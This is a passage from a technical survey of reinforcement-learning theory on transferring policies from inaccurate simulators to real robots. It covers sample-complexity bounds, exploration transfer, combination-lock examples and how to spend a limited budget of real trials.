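If the simulator isn't always optimistic, the returned policy is within ε of the lowest optimal value among the partly repaired simulators. For the simulator with the wrong tap, that value is only 0.5. The robot shoves, succeeds half the time as the simulator predicts, and stops, so it never discovers the good tap from Short, which plays the role of the hidden gate.

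Users may be unable to change the transition probabilities in a complicated physics program. For such simulators, Jiang gives a penalty algorithm that ends a simulated episode at any state-action pair whose simulated transitions the learner has found to be wrong, so that pair earns no future reward. The number of real episodes falls to about X · (X + log(1/δ)) · H²/ε³, but the final policy may be worse because the learner avoids these pairs instead of learning their real transitions. In the puck task with ε = 0.05, the algorithm runs the optimal policy, which has a value of 0.82, but rejects it. It eventually rules out both shoves and returns the policy that always taps, which has a value of 0.72.

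These bounds improve on learning without a simulator only in very large problems. With a total reward of at most 1 and separate states for each step, learning from scratch takes about SA/ε² episodes. If X = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the repair bound is lower only with more than 10 million state-action pairs, and the penalty bound only with more than 100,000. Jiang thinks a better analysis could remove a factor of 1/ε and perhaps reduce the dependence on X. He also considers it a major limitation that X may be large in practice, since a wrong friction coefficient affects every push on the table.

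A looser definition of "wrong" reduces X somewhat. Jiang shows that a pair needs to count as wrong only if its error changes the average of one of the relevant value functions by more than the threshold. A simulator that places the puck a tenth of a millimetre from its true stopping point could then have no wrong pairs, even though its total-variation error is 1.

### Why the data collection has to depend on the simulator

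In both of Jiang's algorithms, the simulator determines which real data the learner collects. Jiang proves that gathering one batch of real data first and combining it with the simulator afterwards can't work with a number of episodes polynomial in X, H and 1/ε, even if the simulator is always optimistic.

We assume, for contradiction, that some algorithm can solve the earlier bandit problem, with one slightly better action, using few real samples collected before it sees the simulator. For each pair of actions, we construct a simulator in which those two have success probability 1/2 + ε and all others have 1/2. If the pair includes the best action, the simulator is optimistic and wrong about only one action, so the algorithm must succeed with it.

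Since the data don't depend on the simulator, the learner can reuse them with all of the roughly A² simulators. It runs the algorithm on about 18 · log(3A) independent batches and takes a majority vote for each simulator. With probability at least 2/3, the best action wins the vote in every simulator that includes it, and no other action does. The learner would then find the best of A actions with a number of samples that grows only like log A. This is impossible because the learner can construct all of these simulators without access to a real one, and the problem without a simulator requires on the order of A/ε² samples.

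The proof rules out collecting real data without looking at the simulator, but it doesn't rule out studying the simulator thoroughly and then running a single planned round of real trials. Jiang's algorithms may switch between simulation and reality many times, and he leaves open whether a few switches would be enough.

### Discarding actions that can't be best

A simulator can also save real samples by showing which actions aren't worth trying. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) study this in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* for discounted problems in which the learner knows a bound on the simulator's error. A bound on the error in the transition probabilities also bounds the error in Q⋆. So if an action's simulated Q-value is far enough below that of the best action in the same state, the action can't be optimal in any environment within the bound.

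In terms of ε_sim, their rule discards an action when its simulated Q-value is about 4ε_sim/(1−γ)² below the best. (They write the rule with a distance that is twice the total variation, and it also allows for small errors in the rewards.) The learner then runs an ordinary algorithm on the N state-action pairs that remain, which takes about

N/((1−γ)³ε²) real samples

in place of SA/((1−γ)³ε²). With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, learning from scratch takes on the order of 40 million samples. If an average of 1.5 actions per state remain, this falls to 15 million.

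A small simulator error is enough to stop the rule from discarding any actions. For γ = 0.9, values can reach 10. With ε_sim = 0.001, the rule discards actions that are worse by 0.4. With ε_sim = 0.025, the required difference rises to 10, so it discards none.

Feng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for small ε, but its N counts only the actions within a smaller distance of the best. If every action in the simulator is either nearly tied for best in its state or clearly bad, the two counts agree and no algorithm can save many more samples. In the best case, only one action per state remains after the bad ones are ruled out, and direct transfer is optimal. If all actions tie in the simulator, as in the construction of Qu and colleagues, the learner needs as many real samples as it would without a simulator.

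In a small experiment on a sailing problem, Feng and colleagues ran Q-learning once from scratch and once starting from the simulator's Q-values. Starting from the simulator's Q-values led to higher rewards early on, but both runs needed the same number of samples to reach the highest rewards. The experiment didn't test their rule for discarding actions, so it supports only their negative result, that an inaccurate simulator may not reduce the number of real samples needed when actions are nearly tied in value.

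The upper bound assumes that the learner can sample any real state and action, which a robot can't do. The lower bound also holds for a learner that has to start each episode from the beginning, because such a learner has less control over which states it samples.

### Finding the errors first

In the hard cases so far, the simulator's errors are either too small to detect with few real samples, or large but possible at any state-action pair. Qu and colleagues exclude small errors by assuming that each simulated transition distribution is either exactly right or wrong by at least β in total variation. They also assume that the learner knows β, and that for every state-action pair, some policy reaches it with probability at least σ at some step. Their algorithm, HySRL, works in two stages.

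In the first stage, the learner explores without regard to reward until it has estimated every row of the real transition table to within β/4. It assigns a state-action pair to the shifted region if the pair's estimated row differs from the simulator's by more than β/2. This sorts every pair correctly because each simulator row is either exact or off by at least β. In the second stage, the learner runs an optimistic algorithm similar to UCB-VI. It uses real data for pairs in the shifted region and simulated data for all others, so its exploration bonus only encourages visits to pairs where the simulator is wrong.

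Let B be the number of pairs in the shifted region. Up to constants and logarithms, HySRL needs

min( H³SA/ε², H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)² ) real transitions.

The last term is the number of samples needed to find the shifted region. It doesn't depend on ε, but it is large because the learner has to check every row, including the accurate ones. HySRL ignores the simulator and learns from scratch when σβ is at most √(S/H) · ε.

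In a problem with S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 10, σβ = 0.1 and 100 shifted state-action pairs, the simulator is correct for 99% of the pairs.

| ε | From scratch | Finding the region | Exploring the region | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10⁷ | none |
| 0.01 | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | none |
| 0.001 | 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 50-fold |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10¹³ | 99-fold |

At ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum total reward, checking the simulator takes a hundred times more real transitions than learning without it. The fiftyfold saving requires ε = 0.001, or 0.01% of the maximum, and the bound there is still 200 billion real transitions. The saving also depends heavily on σβ. If σβ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, finding the region would take 10¹³ transitions and the saving would disappear. These are upper bounds without constants, so a real learner may do better, but they give no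 reason to expect that a robot could use this method to learn from a few hundred trials.

In the gate example, the closed gate is a large simulator error, so HySRL would find it, but only by testing the whole wall. Testing the wall once takes fewer real samples than learning the entire transition table to high precision, and HySRL saves only the difference.

Qu and colleagues tested HySRL on a grid with 16 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps. The "real" grid had three squares that trapped the learner, which the source grid lacked, and HySRL had data from 100,000 source episodes. Averaged over five runs, it found the optimal policy after about a million real transitions, or 50,000 episodes, while BPI-UCBVI, a leading algorithm that uses no simulated data, took longer. The method therefore worked, but it still needed over 15,000 real transitions for each of the grid's 64 state-action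 pairs. In a second test, they set β to 0.45 when its true value was between 0.05 and 0.4. The final policy was only slightly worse and still better than BPI-UCBVI's, so HySRL seems to tolerate violations of its main assumption better than its proof guarantees.

### What the learner has to know about the errors

The assumption that errors are either zero or large is hard to defend for friction or motor strength, which a simulator can get wrong by any amount. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and the condition that the learner can reach every state-action pair. It instead gives the learner an upper limit on the error for each pair.

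The exploration algorithm MIN-UCB-VI keeps two optimistic estimates of each Q-value. One uses only real data, and the other also uses simulated data and accounts for the known bound on the simulator's error. Both are upper bounds on the true value, so the algorithm can always use the smaller one. If the simulator is accurate for a state-action pair, the combined estimate is lower and the learner wastes less time on that pair. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the estimate from real data alone and does no worse than it would without the simulator.

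For the policy returned after K real episodes, they bound the loss by

H · min( √(SA/K), H·ν + √(S/(N_sim/C + K/A)) ), up to logarithms.

Here ν is the largest of the known error limits, on a scale where it is twice the total variation, and N_sim is the number of simulated episodes. C measures how well the simulated data cover the states and actions that the best real policy visits. With unlimited simulated data and a finite C, the second square root vanishes and the bound becomes the smaller of H√(SA/K) and H²ν. The learner then either relies on the simulator and accepts a loss of about H²ν, or needs about H²SA/ε² real episodes, as if it had no simulator. The paper's lower bound has nearly the same form. So two years after Qu and colleagues, a more refined analysis still finds that when the only information is the largest error, the simulator either removes the need for real episodes or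 does not reduce the number needed.

Problem-dependent bounds show that an inaccurate simulator can partly reduce the number of real samples needed. When the aim is low regret, simulated data reduce the number of real samples of an action if the simulator's error for that action is small compared with how much worse the action is than the best one. The learner therefore needs fewer real samples of clearly bad actions that the simulator models roughly correctly, much as in the rule of Feng and colleagues. It uses its real samples on actions that are nearly as good as the best or that the simulator may model poorly.

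All these methods require some knowledge about the errors. Jiang's learner needs a limit on the number of wrong pairs to decide how many records to collect. HySRL needs to know the smallest possible error, and the other methods need a limit on the largest. Wu and colleagues argue that this requirement is unavoidable. They cite a 2024 result by Cheung and Lyu that in bandit problems, which are MDPs with H = 1, no algorithm that uses the biased data can guarantee an improvement over one that ignores them without prior knowledge about the errors. An engineer who knows that only the shove from Start is in doubt can therefore save far more real trials than one who knows that the whole simulator is accurate to within 1%.

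### Mixing several simulators

Sometimes an engineer has several simulators, none of them accurate. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the real transition probabilities are a weighted average of those in K simulators. The weights may vary with the state and action, but only through d known features. For example, if one puck simulator gives the shove a success rate of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, weighting them equally gives the true rate of 0.5. If the same weights are correct for every state and action, the learner has to estimate only one number, the weight on the first simulator.

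Their algorithm starts with all possible weights. In each round it picks the weights under which the best policy would earn the most, and runs that policy in the real environment. If the policy earns what the mixed simulator predicts, the algorithm returns it. If not, the real data rule out a whole slice of the possible weights, and after about dK rounds, up to logarithms, there is nothing left to rule out. With a total reward of at most 1, this takes about

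d³K²H²/ε² real episodes,

whatever the number of states and actions. For two simulators with constant weights (d = 1), H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 episodes. No part of the algorithm depends on where the simulators are wrong, which is why it avoids the cost of searching a large table.

This bound assumes that some mix is exactly right. If the best mix is off by θ, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the transition probabilities and rewards, the final policy can lose another (3√(dK) + 2) · Hθ. In the example this is about 62θ, so an error of 0.01 can lower the policy's value by 0.62 out of a maximum of 1. The bound also assumes that the features are right. If the learner only has a list of N possible feature maps, it can face another form of the hidden-gate problem. Modi and colleagues use a tree with 2^H leaves and two simulators, one in which every leaf gives a reward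 and one in which none does. In the real environment only one leaf gives a reward, and each feature map on the list singles out a different leaf. The learner then has to try almost all of these leaves.

HySRL gives a similar saving with several simulators. A state-action pair needs further real exploration only if every simulator is wrong about it, so B becomes the number of pairs that lie in every simulator's shifted region.

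### Using a biased simulator to reduce noise

A simulator can save some real samples even if it is wrong everywhere, as long as its errors are consistent. *Control variates* are a standard way to do this in statistics. Suppose the learner wants to estimate a policy's real value. It runs the policy in the real environment and pairs each real run with a simulated one that shares the starting state and the policy's random choices. It also estimates the average simulated reward very precisely from many further simulated runs. Then it computes

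average real reward − c · (average reward in the paired simulated runs − overall average simulated reward).

The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is biased. If the paired simulated runs happened to start from easy positions, the real ones probably did too, and the term corrects for this. With the best choice of c, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired rewards. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of real runs needed about fivefold, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

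*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies this to policy gradients, which estimate how a small change to the policy would change its value. It proves that convergence is faster whenever real and simulated samples are correlated. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one, so one test uses the negative of the real reward as the simulated reward. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the same principle to estimating Q-values. Its tests use a simulated hopping robot and a puck-sliding task in which gravity, friction and body lengths differ from the "real" ones.

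The lower bounds still apply when the learner uses control variates. Control variates make each real run more informative about the policies the learner is already trying, but they don't help it choose which policies to try. In the hidden gate example, every run into the wall earns zero reward in both environments, so there is no noise to remove.

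## Can a simulator that is too inaccurate for the task still teach exploration?

Even when a simulator's best policy fails in reality, the simulator can help the learner choose which policies to try there. In exploration transfer, the learner trains policies in the simulator to visit as many kinds of state as possible, runs them in the real environment, and learns the task from the real data they collect. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that this can work with polynomially many real episodes in cases where direct transfer needs exponentially many. They believe theirs was the first proof that a simulator helps when direct transfer fails.

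The idea works because learning to reach a state requires a less accurate simulator than learning to perform a task well. For any policy, the probability of being in a given state at a given step differs between simulation and reality by at most Hε_sim. (This follows from the simulation lemma with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise.) Suppose a policy reaches some state in every simulated episode, but in reality each of the 20 steps to get there carries a 1% risk of failure that the simulator lacks. The real robot reaches the state in 82% of episodes, so it needs about a fifth more episodes to collect the same data. The guarantee for the task itself is far weaker at this error, because direct transfer could lose up to 2H²ε_sim = 8 out of a possible 20.

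### A lock with the error at the end

In their proofs, Wagenmaker and colleagues use a version of the combination lock. The learner starts in a state called In. Up to step H−2, action 1 keeps it there and action 2 sends it to a second state, Out, for the rest of the episode. At step H−1, both actions lead to In with probability 1/2 in the simulator. In one of the two possible real environments, action 1 leads to In with probability 1/2 + ε_sim and action 2 with probability 1/2 − ε_sim. In the other, the two probabilities are swapped.

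Ending the episode In gives a reward of 1. A learner that takes action 2 earlier, at step h, gets 1/2 + ε_sim · (1/2 − h/(4H)) immediately and nothing afterwards. (The paper's formula also gives this reward at step H−1, which would change the optimal policy, so it must be meant only for earlier steps.)

With H = 22 and ε_sim = 0.1, leaving at step 1 is worth 0.549 in every environment. Staying In until the last choice is worth 0.5 in the simulator, so the simulator's best policy leaves at once. In reality, staying is worth 0.6 with the right final action and 0.4 with the wrong one. Direct transfer therefore loses 0.051. To do better, a learner must find out which final action is right, and it can only do so if it is still In at step 21, which requires choosing action 1 twenty times in a row.

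| How the learner collects real data | Chance per episode of being In at step 21 |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random actions | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
| The simulator's best policy, with a random action 20% of the time | 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ |
| A policy trained in the simulator to be In at step 21 | 1 |

The transferred policy with some random actions does worse than purely random play, because it is biased towards leaving at every step. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a learner that collects data this way needs on the order of 2^H real episodes to guarantee a loss below ε_sim/32, however it analyses the data.

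They prove a similar result for a learner without a simulator. It estimates Q-values by least squares and uses epsilon-greedy exploration, which is common in practice: it takes the action that looks best so far, but sometimes a random one. If leaving looks better in the early data, the learner stays In until the end with probability at most about 2^−H per episode. They prove that it needs at least on the order of 2^(H/2) episodes. The exponent seems to be H/2 rather than H because of a loose step in the proof, not because of the lock.

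The last policy in the table works because simulation and reality agree until step 21. The learner therefore reaches the last choice just as easily however wrong the simulator is about that choice. After about 30 tries of each final action, it can tell 0.6 from 0.4 with reasonable confidence.

Wagenmaker and colleagues ran a variant of this lock with ε_sim = 1/2, in which action 1 at step H−1 leads to In with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality, and action 2 always leads Out. Ending In gives a reward of 1/5, and leaving at step h gives 1/8 − h/(8H). For H = 10, leaving at once is worth 0.11, while staying is worth 0.05 in the simulator and 0.15 in reality. Exploration transfer quickly found the best policy. Direct transfer with random actions and Q-learning with random exploration both failed throughout the test. In further runs, averaged over 20 trials, exploration transfer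 needed more real samples when the lock had more steps or more states, but extra actions made little difference. The extra actions all behaved like action 2, so this result is weak evidence about problems where many actions matter.

### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem covers problems with far too many states to list. It makes four assumptions.

The simulator has an error of at most ε_sim, and the learner doesn't need to know this limit.

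The simulator and the real environment are both low-rank MDPs with d features, but their features may be quite different. The learner knows the simulator's features, which makes the simulator a linear MDP, but doesn't know the real environment's. Wagenmaker and colleagues say they assume the simulator's features are known only for convenience, since more complicated algorithms could learn them from free simulated data.

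The learner can reach every feature direction in the simulator. The theorem measures this by λ⋆, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ that the best exploration policy achieves at the hardest step, and requires λ⋆ > 0. PEDEL needs the same condition in the real environment, whereas here it applies only to the simulator. (Taken literally, the condition fails at step 1 whenever d is larger than A, because a single start state has only A feature vectors. Random first actions can do the same job there.)

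Finally, the learner has a class F of candidate Q-functions that is Bellman complete for both environments. Low rank makes this condition easier to meet, because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is always the known reward plus a linear function of the true features. F could therefore consist of all functions that add the reward to a linear function of a candidate feature map, as long as the candidates include the true maps for both environments.

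The learner may run episodes in the simulator, without resets, and request the optimal policy there for any reward function. With the real data, it only has to solve ordinary least-squares problems over F.

### The algorithm

The learner has a budget of T real episodes and divides it into a half and two quarters.

1. In the simulator, find a set of exploration policies for each step h that together cover all feature directions at that step. The learner repeatedly asks for the policy that best fills in the directions it has covered poorly so far. It stops once the simulated data cover every direction well enough. For small enough ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ under these policies is then at least λ⋆/(8d) with high probability, and the learner doesn't need to know λ⋆.
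2. Change each of these policies so that it acts uniformly at random after step h.
3. Spend T/2 real episodes on exploration. In each one, pick a step h at random, pick one of its policies at random, run it and store the data.
4. Fit Q-functions to the real data by least squares, working backwards from the last step. The target at each step is the observed reward plus the highest fitted Q-value at the next state.
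5. Ask the simulator for the policy that is best for the task itself.
6. Run that policy for T/4 real episodes and average its total reward.
7. Run the policy that follows the fitted Q-functions for T/4 real episodes and average its total reward.
8. Return whichever of the two policies earned more.

Because of the comparison at the end, the learner doesn't have to know how accurate the simulator is. If the simulator is very accurate, its best policy is already good enough, and the algorithm can return that policy even if exploration failed.

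On the lock with 22 steps, the learner would be In at step 21 in about one exploration episode in eleven. In most of the others, it follows a policy meant for an earlier step and then leaves that state by acting at random. It would therefore need on the order of a thousand exploration episodes to identify the right final action, compared with tens of millions for random play.

The main theorem of Wagenmaker and colleagues says that if

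ε_sim ≤ λ⋆ / (64dHA³),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy for the real environment, as long as

T ≥ c · d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ · log(H|F|/δ)

for some constant c. The required simulator accuracy doesn't depend on ε. With direct transfer, by contrast, a learner that wants half the loss needs a simulator with half the error. Here it can keep the same simulator and collect more real data.

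### Why covering the simulator almost covers reality

The proof has to show that the real data contain enough information about every state-action pair a good policy might visit. Let C be a number such that, for every policy and every set of state-action pairs, the set appears in the exploration data at least 1/C times as often as the policy visits it, apart from some very rare visits. Least squares makes the Bellman error small on average over the exploration data, so the average error under any other policy is at most about C times larger. The learner then needs on the order of C²H⁴log|F|/ε² episodes, and the difficult part of the proof is bounding C.

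We first look for real state-action pairs that exploration covers poorly. As in a linear MDP, we measure the uncertainty at a pair by φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where φ is the pair's real feature vector and Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the real exploration data. The learner can't compute this, but we can use it in the proof. The average uncertainty over those data is at most d, so exploration reaches a pair with uncertainty above γ with probability at most d/γ.

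Since visiting probabilities differ by at most Hε_sim between the two environments, the same policies meet these pairs in the simulator with probability at most d/γ + Hε_sim. In the simulator, however, the exploration policies cover every feature direction. If any state-action pair in the simulator led to poorly covered states with probability p, exploration would meet the poorly covered pairs with probability at least (λ⋆/(8d)) · p²/A. The factor 1/A appears because the policy then has to pick the right action at random. Combining the two bounds limits p. In the real environment, the chance that any state-action pair leads to a poorly covered state is therefore at most

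ξ = 2 · √( (8dA/λ⋆) · (d/γ + Hε_sim) ).

With γ = d/(Hε_sim), the condition on ε_sim in the theorem gives exactly ξ ≤ 1/A.

A policy can reach poorly covered pairs, but it is unlikely to stay among them. The chance that it meets only such pairs for k steps in a row is at most ξᵏ. With probability at least 1 − κ, it has therefore visited a well-covered pair within the last k steps, where k is about log(1/κ)/log(1/ξ). From that pair, random actions match the policy's next k actions with probability A^(−k). Because k is only logarithmic in 1/κ and ξ ≤ 1/A, the factor Aᵏ is at most about 1/κ. The proof can take κ to be ε/(64H²), which makes this bound polynomial in H and 1/ε.

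The condition is this strict partly because of that last step. Each additional action that random play has to copy makes success A times less likely, so each step in poorly covered regions must be at least A times less likely to compensate.

If ε_sim is below ε/(4H²), direct transfer produces a good enough policy, and the final comparison selects it or one about as good. Otherwise, 1/ε_sim is at most 4H²/ε, so C is at most of order dH⁶/ε³. Substituting this into C²H⁴/ε² gives the theorem's bound of d²H¹⁶/ε⁸.

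Two of the eight powers of 1/ε are easy to remove. The theorem's bound gets worse as the simulator improves, because 1/ε_sim appears in C. But ε_sim is only an upper limit on the error, so the proof can use the largest value that the condition allows. This choice replaces 1/ε² with a factor that depends on d, H, A and λ⋆ but not on ε.

### Why the random actions are necessary

The learner can still need random actions even when its exploration policies cover everything in the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues give a two-step example in which a learner without them fails no matter how many real episodes it collects.

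In the puck example, the robot has four pushes. Push 1 leaves the puck where it is. In the simulator, pushes 2, 3 and 4 each move it to the target half the time. In reality, either push 2 or push 3 succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε_sim, and the robot must find out which. The simulator's features are (1, 0) for push 1 and (0, 1) for the other three, because those three behave identically there. A policy that alternates between pushes 1 and 4 covers both feature directions perfectly, with a smallest eigenvalue of 1/2. But it never tries push 2 or push 3, so its data can't show which of them is better. The robot can only guess, and a wrong guess leaves its success probability ε_sim below the best possible.

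Two environments can have nearly the same transition probabilities but different features. Actions that are redundant in the simulator may not be redundant in reality, and choosing actions at random is a crude way to try them all.

The algorithm as printed never randomizes the first action, so it could fail on this example too. Adding one exploration policy that acts randomly from step 1 fixes this, and the proof implicitly relies on such a policy.

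### How accurate is accurate enough?

The condition on ε_sim is stricter than its polynomial dependence on every parameter suggests. The numbers below come from applying the theorem and don't appear in the paper.

Let d = H = 10, A = 4 and λ⋆ = 0.1. This is a favourable case, because λ⋆ can't be larger than 1/d. The condition becomes

ε_sim ≤ 0.1 / (64 · 10 · 10 · 64) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

With a simulator this accurate, direct transfer needs no real episodes and loses at most 2H²ε_sim ≈ 0.00005 out of a possible total reward of 10. The theorem helps only an engineer who wants a policy closer to optimal than that. The engineer also couldn't realistically check whether the simulator is this accurate, because measuring a single success rate of about one half with a standard error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ takes roughly four trillion real trials.

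Even at the largest error the theorem allows, direct transfer loses at most a fraction λ⋆/(32dA³) of the maximum total reward, whatever the horizon H. This is at most about 0.1% even with two features and two actions, the smallest case of interest, and the loss is usually much smaller.

At ε = 0.00005, the theorem's bound on real episodes, which scales as d²H¹⁶/ε⁸, is about 10⁵² before the constant and the logarithm. Each exploration episode would have to end with about 14 random steps, which is longer than the whole episode. Purely random play with importance sampling has a bound on the order of A^H · H²/ε², or about 10¹⁷ episodes. With these values of d, A and λ⋆, the theorem's bound is smaller than the one for random play only when episodes are longer than about 80 steps. Simulated episodes don't count toward these bounds, but the bound on simulated work is around 10²⁶ calls to the routine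 that trains a policy.

The condition for the lock is 50 times less strict than in the first example. Wagenmaker and colleagues take d = 4, A = 2 and λ⋆ = 1/4, which gives ε_sim ≤ 1/(8192H), or about 0.000012 for H = 10. They summarize this as requiring an error of order 1/H, compared with order ε/H² for direct transfer. That is a fair description of how the bound scales with H, but the constant of 8192 still rules out most simulators.

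The condition can be much stricter than a particular problem requires. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' own test, exploration transfer still worked with ε_sim = 1/2, about 40,000 times the limit for a ten-step lock. The theorem has to allow for errors anywhere, including errors that divert the exploration policies at every step, but in the lock the whole error comes after the last point that exploration has to reach. A robot arm simulator with the wrong friction may be closer to the lock than to the worst case, since the arm can still learn to find and touch the puck, though nothing in the proof supports this judgement. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their condition is necessary.

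I find the lock more convincing than the theorem as a reason to try exploration transfer.

### Exponentially better than what?

The abstract of the published version describes the result as "an exponential improvement over direct sim2real transfer, or learning without access to a simulator". For the second comparison, the lower bound applies only to learners that explore by adding random actions to their current best guess.

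For low-rank MDPs, algorithms such as Opt-AC need only polynomially many real episodes without a simulator, but they require stronger oracles. In the example above, Opt-AC's bound is about 10¹⁸ before the factor for the class size, far below 10⁵². UCB-VI can solve the lock without these oracles.

The simulator replaces the difficult part of those algorithms, working out where to explore next. This can be valuable because optimistic planning with neural networks is hard to carry out, so practitioners mostly use regression with random exploration. With exploration transfer, all the planning happens in the simulator, where it uses no real samples, and the real-world part is simple enough to run on a robot.

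This also explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with the lower bound of Qu and colleagues, who proved that a simulator with a small but non-negligible error reduces the number of real samples by at most a constant factor in the worst case. They compare against the best possible learner without a simulator, and the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over that learner. Exploration is also easy in their hard example. The learner can easily reach the states that matter, but it has to test every action in reality because all actions look alike in the simulator.

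The hidden gate example falls between these two cases. Policies that cover the simulator would send the robot to every section of the wall, so it would eventually find the gate, but the number of trials would still grow with the length of the wall, as it does without a simulator. Exploration transfer helps when the important state is hard to reach and the robot can learn how to reach it in the simulator, but not when there are many equally plausible places to look.

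### Using simulated data to rule out Q-functions

In the same paper, the simulator can also be used to shrink F. The number of real episodes grows with log|F|, and F may have to be very large because the real features are unknown. Many of its candidates may make no sense even in the simulator, and simulated data can rule them out without using real episodes.

The right-hand sides of the real and simulated Bellman equations differ by an amount proportional to Hε_sim, so any function that satisfies the real equation must nearly satisfy the simulated one. At each step, the extended algorithm first fits a Q-function to the simulated data, then fits the real data as before, but only among functions close to the simulated fit. This requires a stronger regression routine that can minimize the error on one dataset while keeping the error on another below a limit.

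The right tolerance depends on ε_sim, which the learner doesn't know, so the algorithm tries a series of tolerances, each half the previous one. It divides the real episodes equally among them, tests the resulting policies in the real environment and keeps the best. The number of tolerances grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so there would be around 26 in the numerical example.

The bound then has log|F̃| in place of log|F|, where F̃ contains only the functions whose average error in the simulated Bellman equation is at most about √(AdH³) · ε_sim under every policy, up to logarithmic factors. The factor d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ and the condition on ε_sim stay the same. Wagenmaker and colleagues don't say how much smaller F̃ typically is. If most candidate functions differ only in states that the simulator models well, the saving could be large, but it can't exceed log|F|.

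### Transferring something other than exploration policies

Soon afterwards, a partly overlapping group tried transferring the simulator's value function instead. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, start from the idea that a simulator may get the details of a hammer blow wrong and still be right that the hammer should move towards the nail. Let V_sim(s) be the value of state s under the policy trained in the simulator. In the real environment, the robot learns to maximize

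r(s₀) + γ · r(s₁) + … + γ^(k−1) · r(s_{k−1}) + γᵏ · V_sim(s_k)

over the next k steps only. With k = 1, it simply tries to move to states that the simulator rates more highly. As k grows, the simulator's influence fades and the objective approaches the real one. The robot learns where to go from simulation and how to get there from real data, and a short horizon keeps the second part easy.

This works if V_sim ranks states in roughly the right order. The lock shows how it can fail otherwise. In the simulator, leaving now is always worth slightly more than leaving later. If k is too short to reach the end of the episode, a robot that optimizes this objective perfectly would therefore leave at step 1 and never learn about the final choice. Exploration policies avoid this problem because they don't depend on the simulator's value estimates, but they also spend real episodes in states that any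 sensible value function would rule out. For a robot with a few hundred trials and a roughly correct simulator, the value function seems the better choice.

*The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024) also assumes low-rank structure, but it requires the features of the new environment to be linear combinations of those in the source environments. The sources become less useful as the coefficients grow. For example, if the sources have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and the new environment needs (0, 1), the combination is 100 times the second vector minus 100 times the first, so small errors in the source features become a hundred times larger. With coefficients that large, transfer is practically impossible. Wagenmaker and colleagues don't need the features to be related at all, but they set a much stricter limit on how much the transition probabilities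 can differ.

*Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) models transition probabilities as the sum of a low-rank part shared across environments and a sparse part specific to each. The lock has this form because the simulator is wrong in only one state at one step. The paper's algorithm explores with upper confidence bounds, so it is an optimistic method, not one of the simple methods that exploration transfer is meant to help.

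A third possibility is to send the robot where the simulator is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* trains a critic to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, then collects more data where the critic succeeds. This concentrates real trials on the simulator's errors instead of spreading them over all its features. But the critic needs some real transitions from a region before it can detect an error there. On the lock, the learner would first have to be In at step H−1, so it would have to explore in some way before it could search for errors.

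Wagenmaker and colleagues also ask whether resetting the simulator to chosen states would further reduce the number of real samples. The method in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* resets the simulator to states the real robot has visited, so that the simulated and real outcomes are comparable. This reduces noise but doesn't help the robot reach new states, and it requires the learner to observe the full real state. Whether resets can improve exploration transfer is still an open question.

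### When exploration is worth its cost

A PAC guarantee ignores the reward that the learner gives up while exploring. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) count this lost reward in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. In their setting, an operator runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines, with a policy from a simulator fitted to past data, but conditions may have changed since then. If a shop keeps ordering the old quantity and sells out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would also have sold.

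This business problem is hard for the same reason as the lock. Data collected by running the simulator's best policy contain no information about actions the policy avoids, so refitting the simulator to those data does not correct the error. Parikh and colleagues prove that if the change affects only an action the policy never takes, the total loss can grow with the square of the running time, whether or not the operator keeps refitting.

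They also prove that the operator can't find such a change without risking a loss. The operator has to try actions that the current simulator predicts are worse, and if nothing has changed and those actions are in fact worse, every trial loses money. When the simulator is still correct, no strategy does better than following its policy. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if there is a real chance that the simulator is wrong about something that data from its own policy would never reveal. If the change has stopped and also appears in the data from the current policy, refitting the simulator to those data is enough.

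## How should a limited number of real trials be spent?

An engineer with a few hundred real episodes can use them to check a policy, gather exploratory data, fine-tune a policy or correct the simulator. Using more episodes for one purpose leaves fewer for the others. Checking means running one fixed policy many times instead of trying as many different things as possible, as exploration does.

### The cost of checking a policy

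Suppose the learner runs a policy π for n real episodes and averages the total rewards. Each total lies between 0 and H, and the episodes are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

P( |average − V_real(π)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²/H²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = H²/(2ε²) · log(2/δ).

With H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 · 3.69, or about 740 episodes. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the simulator's error. It depends on ε and H only through their ratio, so measuring a success rate to within five percentage points also takes about 740 trials.

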